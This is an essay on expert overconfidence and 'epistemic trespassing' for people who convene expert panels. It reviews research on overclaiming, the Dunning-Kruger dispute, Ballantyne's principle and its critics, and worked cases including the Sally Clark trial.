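A Swedish survey did use credentialed experts, but it measured only how much they thought they knew. Hansson, Buratti and Allwood (2017), in *Experts' and Novices' Perception of Ignorance and Knowledge in Different Research Disciplines*, asked people in history, medicine, physics and psychology what percentage they knew of everything there is to know in various subjects, including what nobody has discovered yet. In one of their two studies, 141 people with PhDs estimated 25.9% for their own discipline and 8.3% for the others, while first-year students estimated 16.2% and 9.2%. The PhD holders claimed no more knowledge of other disciplines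 than the students did, which counts against the idea that a doctorate makes people feel knowledgeable about everything.

Only about a fifth of the people Hansson and colleagues invited completed the survey, and modest people may have been more likely to respond. A bigger problem for conveners is that experts who admit they know little about a field may still be confident about a particular question in it. A cardiologist can sincerely rate their knowledge of economics at 5% and still be sure that closing a ward will save money, because it seems like a question about hospitals.

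Physicists in the survey also thought less was known in physics (40%) than in the other three disciplines (49%). Historians leaned slightly the other way. A panel member who shares the physicists' view might take another field's findings to be more settled than they are.

### Claiming to know things that don't exist

An expert might not notice a gap in their knowledge, in part because unfamiliar material can feel familiar. Psychologists study this through overclaiming, which is claiming to know things that do not exist or that one cannot know. They mix invented terms with real ones and ask people how well they know each term. Anyone who claims to know an invented term must be wrong, so researchers can detect false claims of knowledge without fully testing what the person knows.

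In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning found that people overclaim more when they think of themselves as knowledgeable. In one experiment, 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and their knowledge of 15 financial terms. Three of the terms, including "pre-rated stocks", were made up. The people who thought they knew most about finance claimed the most knowledge of the made-up terms, even after the researchers allowed for how much each person really knew.

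*Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do* (Fradera, 2015) describes a test of whether people overclaim knowledge just to look clever. Researchers warned 49 participants that some terms on a list were fake. The warning made participants more cautious overall, but those who rated their own knowledge highly still claimed to know fake terms more often than the rest did.

The researchers then changed how knowledgeable people felt by randomly giving them an easy quiz on famous American cities, a hard quiz on obscure places, or no quiz. The Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge* reports that people who took the easy quiz rated their knowledge of geography more highly and were more likely to claim knowledge of places that don't exist. Because the quizzes were assigned at random, this is good evidence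 that feeling knowledgeable causes overclaiming.

The studies measured how expert people felt, not whether they had credentials, though Fradera's headline calls them experts. The effect was also specific to a subject. People who thought they knew a lot about biology overclaimed about biology in particular. On its own, this suggests that a biologist will overclaim in biology, not in economics. The finding is relevant to trespassing mainly when the biologist regards the other field as part of biology, as a microbiologist might regard epidemiology.

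Real knowledge has the opposite effect. In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) pooled 17 of their own studies and compared experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology. People who knew more about a topic overclaimed less about it, and knowledge made the most difference among those who felt most expert. Atir and colleagues call the protection "modest". Knowledgeable people judged terms more automatically, while less knowledgeable people tended to deliberate and may have talked themselves into thinking a fake term was familiar.

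An expert outside their field may therefore be at particular risk of overclaiming. An immunologist reading a health economics paper has little of the knowledge that protects against it, but may still feel like an expert on medical research. The studies didn't test whether this feeling carries over from one field to another. Hansson's survey suggests that it largely doesn't when people think about whole disciplines, but it seems more likely to when the two fields share a vocabulary.

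What people have just read can also affect how much they think they know. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning's *When do people claim to know the unknowable?* (2025) reports seven studies in which people claimed more knowledge of invented concepts when these appeared among familiar ones. A fake financial term such as "reversed index" seemed more familiar beside "bond" and "debt" than beside "hurdle rate" and "realized volatility". Apparently, people recognised most of the list, concluded that they knew the topic, and so assumed they knew the rest. A briefing pack that opens with a page of basic definitions could have the same effect on a panel.

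It is unclear how much a convener can infer about general overconfidence from overclaiming. *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits* found only a medium-sized correlation between overclaiming and confidence, and suggests that the two may be distinct. Someone who wrongly recognises "annualized credit" won't necessarily give overconfident answers about interest rates.

### How a little training affects confidence

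Panels often prepare members for unfamiliar material with a short tutorial, which may raise their confidence more than it should. Atir and Dunning (2025), in *Learning More Than You Can Know*, found that students who took an introductory finance class afterwards claimed more knowledge of invented finance terms than students in a comparison class. They were also more confident that they could answer questions about those terms, even with incentives at stake. The same thing happened in a psychology and law class, where overclaiming was still elevated two years later.

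Students choose their classes, so those who took finance may already have differed from the others. In two further experiments, Atir and Dunning randomly assigned people to introductory training on GPS or on another topic. Those trained on GPS claimed more knowledge of fake GPS terms. They were also more confident about real material the training hadn't covered, even after the researchers allowed for their test scores. The training made them feel more expert and gave them a rough picture of the subject, which they could fill in with plausible but wrong guesses.

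Sanchez and Dunning (2018), in *Overconfidence among beginners*, found a similar surge in confidence when people learned a new task. Complete beginners weren't especially overconfident, but after a few attempts they formed bold, error-filled theories of the task, and their confidence rose faster than their performance. Later attempts exposed some of the errors, and their confidence levelled off for a while. Panel members who learn some economics over two days of meetings may never reach that stage, because nobody tells them which of their economic judgements were wrong.

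Panels still have reason to brief their members, since a member who has read nothing about health economics is unlikely to judge it better than one who has been briefed. But a tutorial should probably also describe what it leaves out.

### Confidence in wrong answers

Experts can also misjudge their knowledge inside their own field. In Fisher and Keil's *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), people rated how well they could explain a topic, wrote a full explanation, and were then often surprised by how little they understood.

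Fisher and Keil distinguished passive expertise, which people pick up from everyday life, from formal expertise, which comes from years of study. People with more education accurately judged their understanding of everyday topics but overestimated their understanding of topics from the subject they had studied. Fisher and Keil attribute this to people remembering that they once understood the subject and not realising how much detail they have since forgotten.

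Self-assessment was worse inside the area of study, which is nearly the reverse of what a study of trespassing would need to show. Hansson and colleagues also note that formal expertise meant only a completed bachelor's degree, so the results may not apply to a working researcher who uses the material every week. They may apply better to a panel member who trained as a chemist 25 years ago and has run a research agency since. A convener who counts that person as the panel's chemist could be relying on knowledge the person no longer has.

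Han and Dunning (2024) tested more convincing experts in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*. They asked experts and nonexperts questions about climate science, psychological statistics and investment, and recorded how confident each person was in each answer. One statistics question asked whether a p-value of 0.03 means that the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true. It doesn't, though many people who use p-values think it does.

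The experts were less overconfident overall than the nonexperts and more confident in their right answers, but they were at least as confident in their wrong answers. Their resolution, or how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, was about as low as the nonexperts'. The John Templeton Foundation, which supported the research, explains that the experts were less overconfident because they got more answers right, not because they were better at sensing when they were wrong.

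That matters outside the field, where experts get fewer answers right. The table uses invented figures to show what could happen to someone whose confidence in right and wrong answers stayed the same when they changed field.

| Person | Right answers | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert in their own field | 80% | 90% | 75% | 87% | 7 points |
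| Layperson | 55% | 75% | 70% | 73% | 18 points |
| Same expert outside their field | 55% | 90% | 75% | 83% | 28 points |

In this example, the expert is better calibrated than the layperson in their own field and worse calibrated outside it, even though their habits haven't changed. The last row is a guess, because Han and Dunning didn't test anyone outside their field. The IT professionals and students widened their ranges on unfamiliar percentage questions, which suggests that most people's confidence would drop somewhat outside their field.

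The experts' confidence in their wrong answers is also weaker evidence against them than it seems. Experts have probably learned the answers to the easy questions, so many of the questions they still get wrong involve a common misconception, like the one about p-values, and people who hold a misconception feel sure of it. A layperson who gets the same question wrong may be guessing and know it.

Chuck Dinerstein, a physician at the advocacy group American Council on Science and Health, describes a further analysis in *'Trust Me, I'm an Expert'* (2024). When Han and Dunning adjusted for how hard the questions were, the experts were no longer better calibrated and were more overconfident than the nonexperts. People are usually more overconfident on hard questions, so the adjustment compares the two groups on questions that are equally hard for each. This result may be the study's best hint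 of how overconfident experts would be outside their field, where almost every question is hard for them.

### Whether confidence is a personal habit

Experts would be slow to notice that they had left their field if their confidence depended more on temperament than on what they knew. Several studies suggest that confidence is more stable across topics than accuracy is. In *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population*, 473 people did two tasks. Their confidence on one task correlated 0.52 with their confidence on the other, while their accuracy correlated only 0.26. According to the paper, the measure of confidence may contain less random noise than some of the other measures, which would exaggerate the difference.

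*Metacognitive biases in anxiety-depression and compulsivity extend across perception and memory* adjusted the difficulty of a visual task and a memory task for each person until everyone got about 71% of the answers right on both, so that differences in accuracy could not explain who was more confident. People who were more confident on one task were still usually more confident on the other. Psychologists who study intelligence tests have found much the same. *Low Correlations between Intelligence and Big Five Personality Traits* describes a study in which confidence ratings on five tests reflected a single underlying trait, separate from the one behind people's scores.

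The correlation between people's confidence on different tasks varies in size between studies. In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, which used four kinds of task, most of the correlations were between 0.21 and 0.39. People were also more confident on the tasks they did better at, so their confidence depended on more than temperament.

These correlations show that the most confident people on one task tend to be among the most confident on another, but not that anyone's confidence stays at the same level. If every member of a panel became 30 points less confident outside their field, the correlation could still be perfect, because their order would be unchanged. The participants were also members of the public doing short laboratory tasks, so the results may not apply to experts judging questions outside their field, such as a toxicologist assessing tax policy.

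A panel member who sounds surer than a colleague about an unfamiliar question may simply be a more confident person. A chair can't correct for temperament just by remembering who is usually confident, because even the correlation of 0.52 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in confidence between people.

### The Dunning-Kruger dispute

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the best-known explanation for why people miss their own incompetence. In 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning gave people tests of reasoning and similar skills and asked them to estimate how well they had done. The worst quarter greatly overestimated their performance, while the best quarter slightly underestimated theirs. Kruger and Dunning argued that the skill poor performers lack is the same skill they would need to spot their mistakes. For example, someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar can't tell when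 a sentence breaks them.

This argument seems to apply well to trespassing. An epidemiologist who can't assess an economic model also can't tell that their own assessment of it is poor. In Conversable Economist's *Interview with David Dunning of Dunning Kruger Fame* (2024), Dunning said that trespassing was common during the pandemic, but that was an impression. The 1999 studies compared weak and strong performers on the same test and didn't test the strong performers in a subject where they were weak.

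Critics also doubt that the dual burden explains the results. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, argue that the pattern is regression to the mean. When two measures are only loosely related, people at the extreme on one will usually be less extreme on the other. The 25 shortest people in a group of 100 won't all be among the 25 lightest, so on average they will rank higher for weight than for height. Likewise, people with the lowest test scores will rank higher on their self-estimates than on the test.

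A calculation shows how this can produce the famous graph. In one of the 1999 studies, people placed themselves at about the 65th percentile on average, although the true average must be the 50th. Suppose everyone starts from 65 and moves their guess up or down by 0.3 points for each point their true rank is above or below 50. People in the bottom quarter have an average rank of 12.5, so they guess about 54, which is 41 points too high. People in the top quarter have an average rank of 87.5, so they guess about 76, which is 11 points too low. Weak performers then look very overconfident and strong ones slightly modest, even though everyone used the same rule and has equally poor insight.

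The same calculation predicts the reverse pattern on a test that feels hard, because people then tend to rate themselves below average. If they start from 35 instead of 65, the bottom quarter will guess only 11 points too high and the top quarter 41 points too low. Katherine Burson and colleagues found this kind of reversal in 2006, when they made a quiz harder by requiring very precise answers. A dual burden can't easily explain why the best performers misjudge themselves most.

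McIntosh and colleagues tested the two explanations in 2019 by having people point at dots on a touchscreen. Inaccurate people overestimated their success more, as usual, and were worse at telling which of their attempts had hit. The researchers then gave inaccurate people bigger dots and accurate people smaller ones, so that everyone hit about half the time. The inaccurate people no longer overestimated more than the others, though they were still worse at telling hits from misses. So poor performers did have less insight, but this hadn't caused the classic pattern.

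According to Replication Index, a site critical of the Dunning-Kruger effect, Kruger and Dunning answered an early version of the objection in 2002 by focusing on whether the tests were unreliable. The site argues that this missed the main point, because comparing self-estimates with scores would produce the pattern even with perfectly reliable tests. *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (Dunning, 2022) points out that researchers have since found the effect among medical residents, gun owners, debate teams and others. McIntosh and Della Sala accept that the pattern is common, but this doesn't show what causes it, since a statistical artefact would appear in all those groups too.

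Regression to the mean can make weak performers look more overconfident than strong ones, but it can't make a whole group overconfident on average. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* describes a 2025 study by Patrick Heck and colleagues, who surveyed about 3,000 tournament chess players. The players overestimated their skill by an average of 89 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for chess. A player rated 89 points above an opponent should score about 63% of the points against them. The players were overconfident even though they get a precise, public rating that changes with their results, and few panel members have ever had feedback like that on their judgement.

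A convener doesn't need to settle this dispute, because on either view a single overall self-rating is a poor guide to how someone will perform. Asking members whether they feel competent on a question is therefore a weak check. More detailed questions may work better. McIntosh and Della Sala describe a 2017 study by Ed Nuhfer and colleagues of more than a thousand people, from new undergraduates to professors. Participants rated themselves on many separate aspects of scientific practice, then took a matching test. Most rated themselves fairly accurately, and underestimates were as common as overestimates.

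### Transitive expert error

Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, hypothesises that experts outside their field will sometimes do worse than novices, whereas the accounts above all allow that they do no worse. The paper uses "transitive expert error" to mean mistakes that experts make on problems that look like their usual work but have different underlying causes. On this hypothesis, the expert recognises a familiar pattern and feels as confident as usual, so they have no reason to stop and check, while a novice sees no familiar pattern and proceeds carefully.

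Mars expects the error to be worst when two fields share vocabulary, when people demand an immediate answer, and when feedback comes late or never. For example, "transmission" means the spread of a pathogen to an infectious disease specialist and the spread of information or losses to a financial analyst. Expert panels often meet all three conditions.

The paper presents no new data, although Mars states in the abstract that experts "reliably underperform novices" on such problems. Its main example is the 2008 financial crisis, which Mars attributes partly to physicists and mathematicians who applied their methods to markets. But novices built no models to compare with theirs, and people trained in finance also made bad bets in 2008. Mars also cites Tetlock's forecasting research as evidence that experts fail outside their fields, but Tetlock found that they forecast about as well there as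 specialists did.

Other research makes the idea plausible but doesn't confirm it. Specialists lean toward explanations from their own specialty, and baseball fans did worse than other people on word puzzles designed to mislead them. But solving word puzzles is different from judging questions in a neighbouring field. The scientists who answered GPQA questions outside their subject scored above chance, and Rein and colleagues didn't compare them with people who had no scientific training.

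Mars says an experiment is forthcoming. In a good one, the researchers would verify the experts' competence in their field and recruit novices of similar general ability who had no training in that field or in a second one. Both groups would answer questions from the second field that sounded like questions from the experts' own field. The experts' usual reasoning would give the right answer to half of these questions and the wrong answer to the other half.

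For instance, infectious disease epidemiologists could answer questions about how losses spread between banks. Cutting links between banks can stop a large loss from spreading, just as reducing contacts slows an infection. But more links can help banks share and absorb a small loss, so an epidemiologist who always recommends cutting links would sometimes be wrong. The researchers would also need some finance questions that don't resemble epidemiology, to check that the epidemiologists aren't simply worse at finance than the novices.

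If Mars's hypothesis is right, the epidemiologists will beat the novices when their usual reasoning works and lose to them when it doesn't, and they will feel equally sure both times. If they lost and felt less sure, their expertise would be misleading them, but a chair would get some warning. If they tied with the novices but felt surer, the result would be ordinary overconfidence, and Mars's new term would be unnecessary. Researchers could also randomly give half the participants a tight deadline to test whether panels can reduce the problem by allowing more time.

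## When an outsider's judgement deserves weight

An outsider's judgement deserves weight when it concerns something the outsider is competent to assess, or when other people can check the reasoning. It deserves much less when the panel would have to take the outsider's word for it. Members can't be relied on to sort their own opinions this way, because their confidence seems to fall too little when they leave their field, so the convener needs a test to apply. Philosophers have mostly argued about the test Ballantyne proposed, especially how often an expert can pass it.

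### Ballantyne's principle

Ballantyne imagines an expert who has answered a hybridized question and then thinks about how they reached the answer. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. The question draws on two fields, and the expert is confident of an answer to it.
2. The other field has relevant evidence or skills, and the expert has too little of one or both to count as an expert there.
3. The expert therefore reached the answer without some of the relevant evidence or skills.
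4. That is not a reliable or responsible way to answer such a question, which requires expertise in both fields.
5. The expert therefore has a reason to be less confident, unless they have good reason to think that nothing was wrong with answering as they did.

Ballantyne calls this last kind of reason a "defence". He thinks an expert without one should usually either learn the other field or stop being confident in an answer to the whole question.

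The principle gives experts a reason to lower their confidence, but Ballantyne leaves open by how much. A panel can sometimes work out an upper limit. Suppose a screening programme is worth funding only if the test detects the disease early and the programme costs less than the alternatives. A radiologist is 95% sure of the first and, if asked, 60% sure of the second. The radiologist can't reasonably be more than 60% sure that the programme is worth funding, or 57% if the two judgements are independent. A radiologist who claims to be 90% sure has probably not taken the programme's costs into account.

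Experts can also make conditional claims, which Ballantyne treats as part of their own field. An epidemiologist can say that an outbreak will shrink if closing schools cuts contacts by a third, and leave others to judge whether closing schools would cut contacts that much. Experts also don't trespass when they accept what a specialist says. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, takes trespassing to be, at its core, relying on oneself without the grounds to do so. A toxicologist who repeats an economist's cost estimate and credits the economist is therefore not trespassing.

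### The three defences

One defence of an outsider's judgement is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. Ballantyne uses it himself against astrologers, who have evidence and skills he lacks but no reliable method. It would also cover an expert who knew that the other field's findings could only support their view. Ballantyne thinks experts can rarely use this defence, because the evidence on an interdisciplinary question usually points in several directions, and because researchers are quick to dismiss work they don't do. He studies the nature of knowledge, and many philosophers from other subfields have told him that one of his subfield's best-known puzzles is a waste of time. An expert could study the other field until they could show that it was worthless, but by then they would no longer be an outsider.

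An expert might instead claim that evidence from their own field settles the question. Ballantyne replies that such an expert has to explain why other qualified people are still arguing about it. This is a good reply in a long-running controversy, such as the one over free will, but it is weaker against someone who has found a mistake in a document that few people have read closely, since other experts may not have debated it yet. Panels often review documents like that, so their members can probably use this defence more often than the philosophers and scientists Ballantyne had in mind.

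Ballantyne expects one of the most common defences of judging outside one's field to be that the expert's skills transfer. Richard Dawkins, for example, has suggested that philosophers of religion have no expertise that a scientist like him would lack. Even when the skills do transfer, the defence is incomplete, because the expert may still not have seen the evidence.

Ballantyne also doubts that experts can tell when their skills have transferred. Experiments show that small changes of setting can prevent transfer, and an outsider has no record in the new field to check. If a classical pianist claims to be able to play bebop without having studied jazz, it makes sense to ask for a performance. General strategies such as "consider other explanations" don't help much, because thinking of other explanations requires knowledge of the subject. An expert's claim that their skills transfer is strongest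 when they have independent reason to believe that the two problems have the same underlying structure. A statistician who moves from crop trials to drug trials often has such a reason, because both depend on random assignment.

### Whether the defences are really so rare

Levy and Varley think that experts judging outside their field have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they don't conclude that trespassing is usually fine, because the outsider must also know how and to whom to defer. This means taking the field's opinions and the shape of its debates very seriously and being careful about dissenting. They call this a sense of the "guardrails". It's largely a practical skill that comes from long experience in a field, and they think outsiders almost always lack it.

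So Levy and Varley weaken one part of Ballantyne's argument but end up nearly as strict. Their requirement explains how a clever outsider can read the right papers, reason well and still go wrong. An economist new to vaccine research might give equal weight to a result that immunologists regard as solid and one they stopped believing years ago, because nothing in the published papers distinguishes them. But the requirement seems too strong for narrow claims, since someone can notice that a column of figures doesn't add up without having a feel for the field's debates.

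Another objection to Ballantyne is that fields overlap, so an expert in one is often competent in part of another. Lung specialists, for example, have to learn a lot about drugs. If a pharmacist makes a basic mistake about a common inhaler, the lung specialist can say so with some authority and the pharmacist should listen. The same specialist has no such authority over an unusual interaction between two cancer drugs. On this view, the second step of Ballantyne's argument is often false for the particular claim at issue, even though it's true of the field as a whole. Ballantyne could accept this, since he defines a field by its questions and allows it to be very narrow. But it means a convener should focus less on whether the member is a pharmacist than on whether the claim falls in the area that both professions learn.

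Experts themselves find that area hard to define. In *Advocacy*, based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, some suggested that their training let them speak about neighbouring fields with more authority than a layperson but less than a specialist. That seems right on average. However, neighbouring fields are also where experts are most likely to mistake an unfamiliar problem for a familiar one. A convener who hears "it's close to what I do" should therefore ask how close, and a competent expert should be able to say where the overlap ends.

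Outsiders have less to offer when specialists disagree. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* argues that laypeople, including experts in other fields, are badly placed to settle these disputes, because they usually have only a broad grasp of the science and the disputes depend on details. A physicist on a pandemic panel may understand how an epidemic model works but have no sound basis for choosing between two teams of modellers who disagree about one of its inputs.

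### Whether the idea protects weak fields

The economist Noah Smith makes a more hostile criticism in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*. He asks who gets to decide that someone is trespassing. He argues that, in practice, experts are people whom other members of the same community call experts, and that such a community can claim authority over a subject for years without knowing much about it, which he calls "squatting". One of his examples is the "freshwater" school of macroeconomics. He says its members cited one another's papers and won Nobel prizes for models that bore little resemblance to the real economy, then gave bad advice in the financial crisis.

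Ballantyne partly answers this, because an outsider who knows that a field is unsound can argue in their defence that it has nothing relevant to offer. But he also advises outsiders who only suspect that a field is a sham to hear from its apparent experts, who may show them that they have misunderstood it. If Smith is right about squatters, those experts are the least likely to confirm the suspicion. Ballantyne's advice works when outsiders have underrated a sound field but fails when the field is unsound, and an outsider may not know which is the case.

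It isn't obvious who else should decide who counts as an expert. *Expertise, Disagreement, and Trust in Vaccine Science and Policy* points out that if an expert is someone who tends to hold true beliefs, only a person who already knows the truth can identify the experts. In *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, Watson (2025) opposes the proposal that people have expert authority only if the public regards them as experts, and argues that the public isn't equipped to settle disputes between experts.

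A convener can partly avoid the problem by looking for results that people outside the field can check. As Smith notes, chemists can make useful things happen and tell a factory how to repeat them, which cranks can't do. Fields without such results deserve less protection from outsiders. Ballantyne's argument assumes that the other field's resources would have made the answer reliable, but Tetlock's political specialists forecast no better than experts from other specialties. If a specialist's knowledge doesn't improve forecasts, lacking it is only a weak reason to distrust an outsider's forecast.

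Smith also argues that outsiders bring benefits that Ballantyne ignores. He describes a study by Marion Poetz, Nikolaus Franke and Martin Schreier, who asked hundreds of roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to make safety gear comfortable enough to wear. Each group came up with more novel solutions for the other groups' gear than for its own. Smith adds that outsiders feel less pressure to agree with a field's consensus, and credits the writer Zeynep Tufekci with helping to overturn official advice against masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

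These are good reasons to let outsiders speak, but not to give their votes equal weight. A novel idea for a knee pad may still be a bad one, and someone has to test it. Smith's list of successful outsiders omits most of the failures, although he acknowledges that many cranks spread false claims about the virus at the same time. He also says that the critics who exposed the fields he considers weak were mostly scholars from adjacent ones, which fits the view that overlapping competence makes an outsider worth hearing.

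Either side of a dispute can also accuse the other of trespassing. Appavoo accuses the Canadian breast-screening panels of it because specialists in other diseases judged mammography, and complains that breast specialists could contribute mainly by filling in an emailed form. A specialist in reviewing evidence could reply that the radiologists were trespassing when they judged the quality of a trial. Both complaints could be partly right, so a convener should ask which claim each accusation applies to.

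### What an outsider owes the people listening

Ballantyne's principle covers only experts who recognise that they are missing something. DiPaolo instead objects to trespassing as an abuse of expert authority that neglects the vulnerability of novices, who have to rely on experts because they can't check what experts tell them. His objection applies whether or not trespassers notice that they have left their field, and it explains why the audience matters. If a cardiologist speculates about costs in front of a health economist, the economist will probably correct the figure, but a lay chair may write it down.

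A panel can misuse an expert's authority even when no member oversteps. If it averages its members' scores, the cardiologist's score for cost-effectiveness counts as much as the economist's, and a minister who reads only the average can't separate the two scores.

Mikkel Gerken, another philosopher, has proposed that experts who speak outside their field should make clear that they aren't giving expert testimony if listeners are likely to think they are, or could reasonably think so. Satta argues that this guideline is too weak for witnesses in court, and that they should make no claim outside their expertise if only a qualified expert could normally make it.

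His example is Curtis Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV who spat at a guard in 1988. The state charged him with attempted murder, which required an act that could have caused death. Saliva doesn't transmit HIV. Four people testified as experts on the virus, including a psychologist with no medical training and an orthopaedic surgeon who had begun reading about AIDS on her own. Both said spitting could transmit it. The only witness for the defence, who ran a virology laboratory and a research programme on HIV, said nobody had shown that it could. The jury convicted Weeks, and an appeals court upheld the verdict because the jurors had chosen to believe the witnesses who said transmission was possible.

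The case also shows that trespassing comes in degrees. The prosecution's other witness, an infectious disease physician, put the possibility at "low but certainly not zero". Satta suggests that even he may have been slightly outside his field, because nothing in the record showed that he had researched HIV.

An expert panel is less dangerous than a jury trial in one respect, because its members can question one another, so Gerken's guideline is probably strict enough for their discussions. A written recommendation is more like testimony in court, because readers will take everything in it as the panel's expert view, and a later summary may omit spoken caveats. A convener could reasonably let outsiders say almost anything in discussion, provided they say when they are speaking outside their field, and apply Satta's stricter rule to what the panel publishes.

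### Crossing with an insider's help

Ballantyne suspects that people must trespass to answer most important questions, and suggests that they shouldn't do it alone. He borrows the legal term "easement", a right to cross someone else's land. If an outsider takes their answer to a colleague in the other field, who tests it and finds that it sounds right, the outsider's view becomes more reasonable, even though the outsider still lacks the colleague's knowledge. In *Trespassing Testimony in Scientific Collaboration* (2023), Gerken likewise argues that scientists who speak about a collaborator's field can seriously hamper the joint work, but don't always, and may even improve it.

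Ballantyne raises two difficulties that he doesn't resolve. The outsider may not know whether the colleague's views are typical of the field, or what to do if other qualified people disagree with the colleague. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy argues that the usual signs don't solve this. A practised debater can sound better than a real expert. Agreement among experts is good evidence only if they reached their views independently enough. But scientists have to depend on one another for a great deal, and it takes knowledge of the field to judge how much is too much.

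A convener is usually an outsider too, so they can't tell from an insider's approval alone whether a claim is sound. Approval helps most when the insider explains which parts of the claim they checked and which parts colleagues would dispute. An insider who says only "that sounds right" may just be polite, or too busy to check.

### Two cases

Suppose a statistician on a medical panel reads in a paper that 47% of the 20 patients who took a new drug improved. Nine patients out of 20 would be 45% and ten would be 50%, so no whole number of patients gives 47%. The statistician says the paper contains an error.

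The panel should accept at once that the two figures don't fit together, because this is a question within the statistician's field and anyone with a calculator can check it. But the mismatch may not be an error. If one patient withdrew and nine of the remaining 19 improved, the rate would be 47%. A statistician who had worked on clinical trials would know to look for withdrawals before accusing anyone of a mistake, which is the kind of practical knowledge Levy and Varley have in mind. A clinician is better placed to judge how much the discrepancy matters, because that depends on why the patient left. If the statistician goes on to say that doctors should stop prescribing the drug, having spotted the discrepancy adds little weight to that opinion.

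Suppose an eminent clinician supports a drug that patients take for six months. In a study of the drug, 100 patients started it, 20 died before finishing, and 64 were alive after a year. The study leaves out the 20 and reports that 80% of those who finished survived the year, compared with 64% of 100 untreated patients. A statistician objects that the study should count everyone who started. The clinician replies that patients who died early never had the full treatment, so they can't show whether it works.

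The mistake here is statistical, although the claim sounds like medical knowledge. The comparison leaves early deaths out of the treated group but not the untreated group. Among all 100 treated patients, 64% survived, the same rate as in the untreated group. None of Ballantyne's defences helps the clinician. Statistics is clearly relevant. The clinician may have watched treated patients thrive for thirty years, but most of those patients will have lived long enough to finish the course, so this experience contains the same error. And skill in diagnosing a patient doesn't carry over to deciding which patients belong in a comparison.

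The clinician could still raise a point that deserves weight. If the untreated patients had been much sicker at the start, the comparison would be unfair in a way the statistician might not notice. A clinician who had designed trials might also understand the statistician's objection well enough to answer it, and should do so in the statistician's terms. The panel shouldn't accept seniority in place of an answer. In the English murder trial of Sally Clark, a paediatrician's standing helped a badly mistaken probability reach the jury.

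The statistician and the clinician both went beyond their fields at some point. But the statistician's main claim took a minute to check, while the clinician asked the panel to trust a judgement that clinical experience couldn't support.

### Questions for a member who wants to speak outside their field

A chair can put these questions without accusing anyone of trespassing, and should put them to senior members as readily as to junior ones.

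- *Which part of the question does your claim answer?* The statistician could have answered "whether these two figures are consistent". A member who can only answer "whether the drug works" is probably claiming too much.
- *Can someone here check your reasoning, or would we be taking your word for it?* If others can check it, the panel should do so and then largely forget who raised the point.
- *What might a specialist in the other field know that would change your mind?* Someone who can't think of anything may not know enough about the field to dismiss it.
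- *When have you judged this kind of question before, and how did you find out whether you were right?* Years of practice in the member's own field don't answer this.
- *Who in the other field agrees with you, and why do the others disagree?* Satta notes that when an outsider testifies, it may be because no qualified expert was willing to make the claim. Smith's squatters show that there can be another explanation, but the member should be able to give it.
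- *How should we record what you have said?* The member might want it down as a question for the specialists, or as a conditional claim that depends on their answer. If the member wants the panel to record it as an expert judgement, the earlier answers should justify that.

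## Splitting the panel's question by the fields it needs

A chair can ask those questions only after a member has offered an opinion. The convener can prevent much of the trouble before inviting anyone, by splitting the panel's question into parts and naming the field each part needs. Most panel questions need more than one field, so a panel of eminent people from a single discipline will usually lack an expert on some parts.

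### How to make the split

The convener splits the panel's question by working out what the answer depends on. Suppose a panel must say whether a city should replace its lead water pipes this year. The answer depends on how much lead reaches people's taps, how much harm that amount does, and what the work would cost. A part is small enough when one person could plausibly be an expert on all of it. It helps to name the field for each part by what someone must have done to answer it reliably, such as "has measured lead in household water," because a label like "chemistry" is too broad to identify the right person.

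The convener then draws a grid with a row for each part and a column for each member. Each cell shows whether the member is an expert on that part, knows enough to question an expert, or neither. If a part has no expert, the convener can recruit one, commission a written answer from outside, or have the panel adopt an assumption and label it as one. Otherwise the member from the nearest field will probably answer it.

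The grid should also record what evidence each expert will have and how the parts combine. If a recommendation is right only when every part is true, the panel should be no surer of it than of the least certain part.

### The Sally Clark trial

Sally Clark, an English solicitor, lost her son Christopher at 11 weeks old in December 1996 and her son Harry at 8 weeks old in January 1998. In November 1999 a jury convicted her of murdering both. The Court of Appeal later quashed the convictions, and its judgment, *Clark, R v* (2003), explains why and sets out what the jury heard about probability.

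The paediatrician Roy Meadow, a prosecution witness, relied on a government-funded study for which he was writing a preface. The study covered cot death, or sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), in which a baby dies and nobody can find the cause. It estimated the chance of a cot death at 1 in 8,543 for a family with none of its three risk factors, such as a smoker in the home. Meadow squared this figure to get about 1 in 73 million for two such deaths, and told the jury that this would happen by chance about once every hundred years.

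Multiplying is correct only if a first cot death leaves the chance of a second unchanged. But siblings share genes and a home, so a family that has lost one baby may be at higher risk of losing another. If a first death raised the chance of a second to 1 in 100, for example, the chance of both would be 1 in 854,300, about 85 times as high as Meadow's figure. The Lawyer's *The numbers game* reports that a writer named Watkins suggested in the *British Medical Journal* that the true figure could be as high as 1 in 8,500. That is about the upper limit, because it is roughly the chance of both deaths if a first made a second certain.

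Meadow compared the two deaths to backing an 80-to-1 winner of the Grand National, a horse race, four years running. Races in different years are close to independent, so the comparison assumed that the deaths were too, which was the point in doubt. The Court of Appeal pointed to a simpler check on his figure. The Clarks had been in a scheme that supports parents through their next baby after a cot death, and the judges said this scheme would be wasted effort if Meadow's figure were right.

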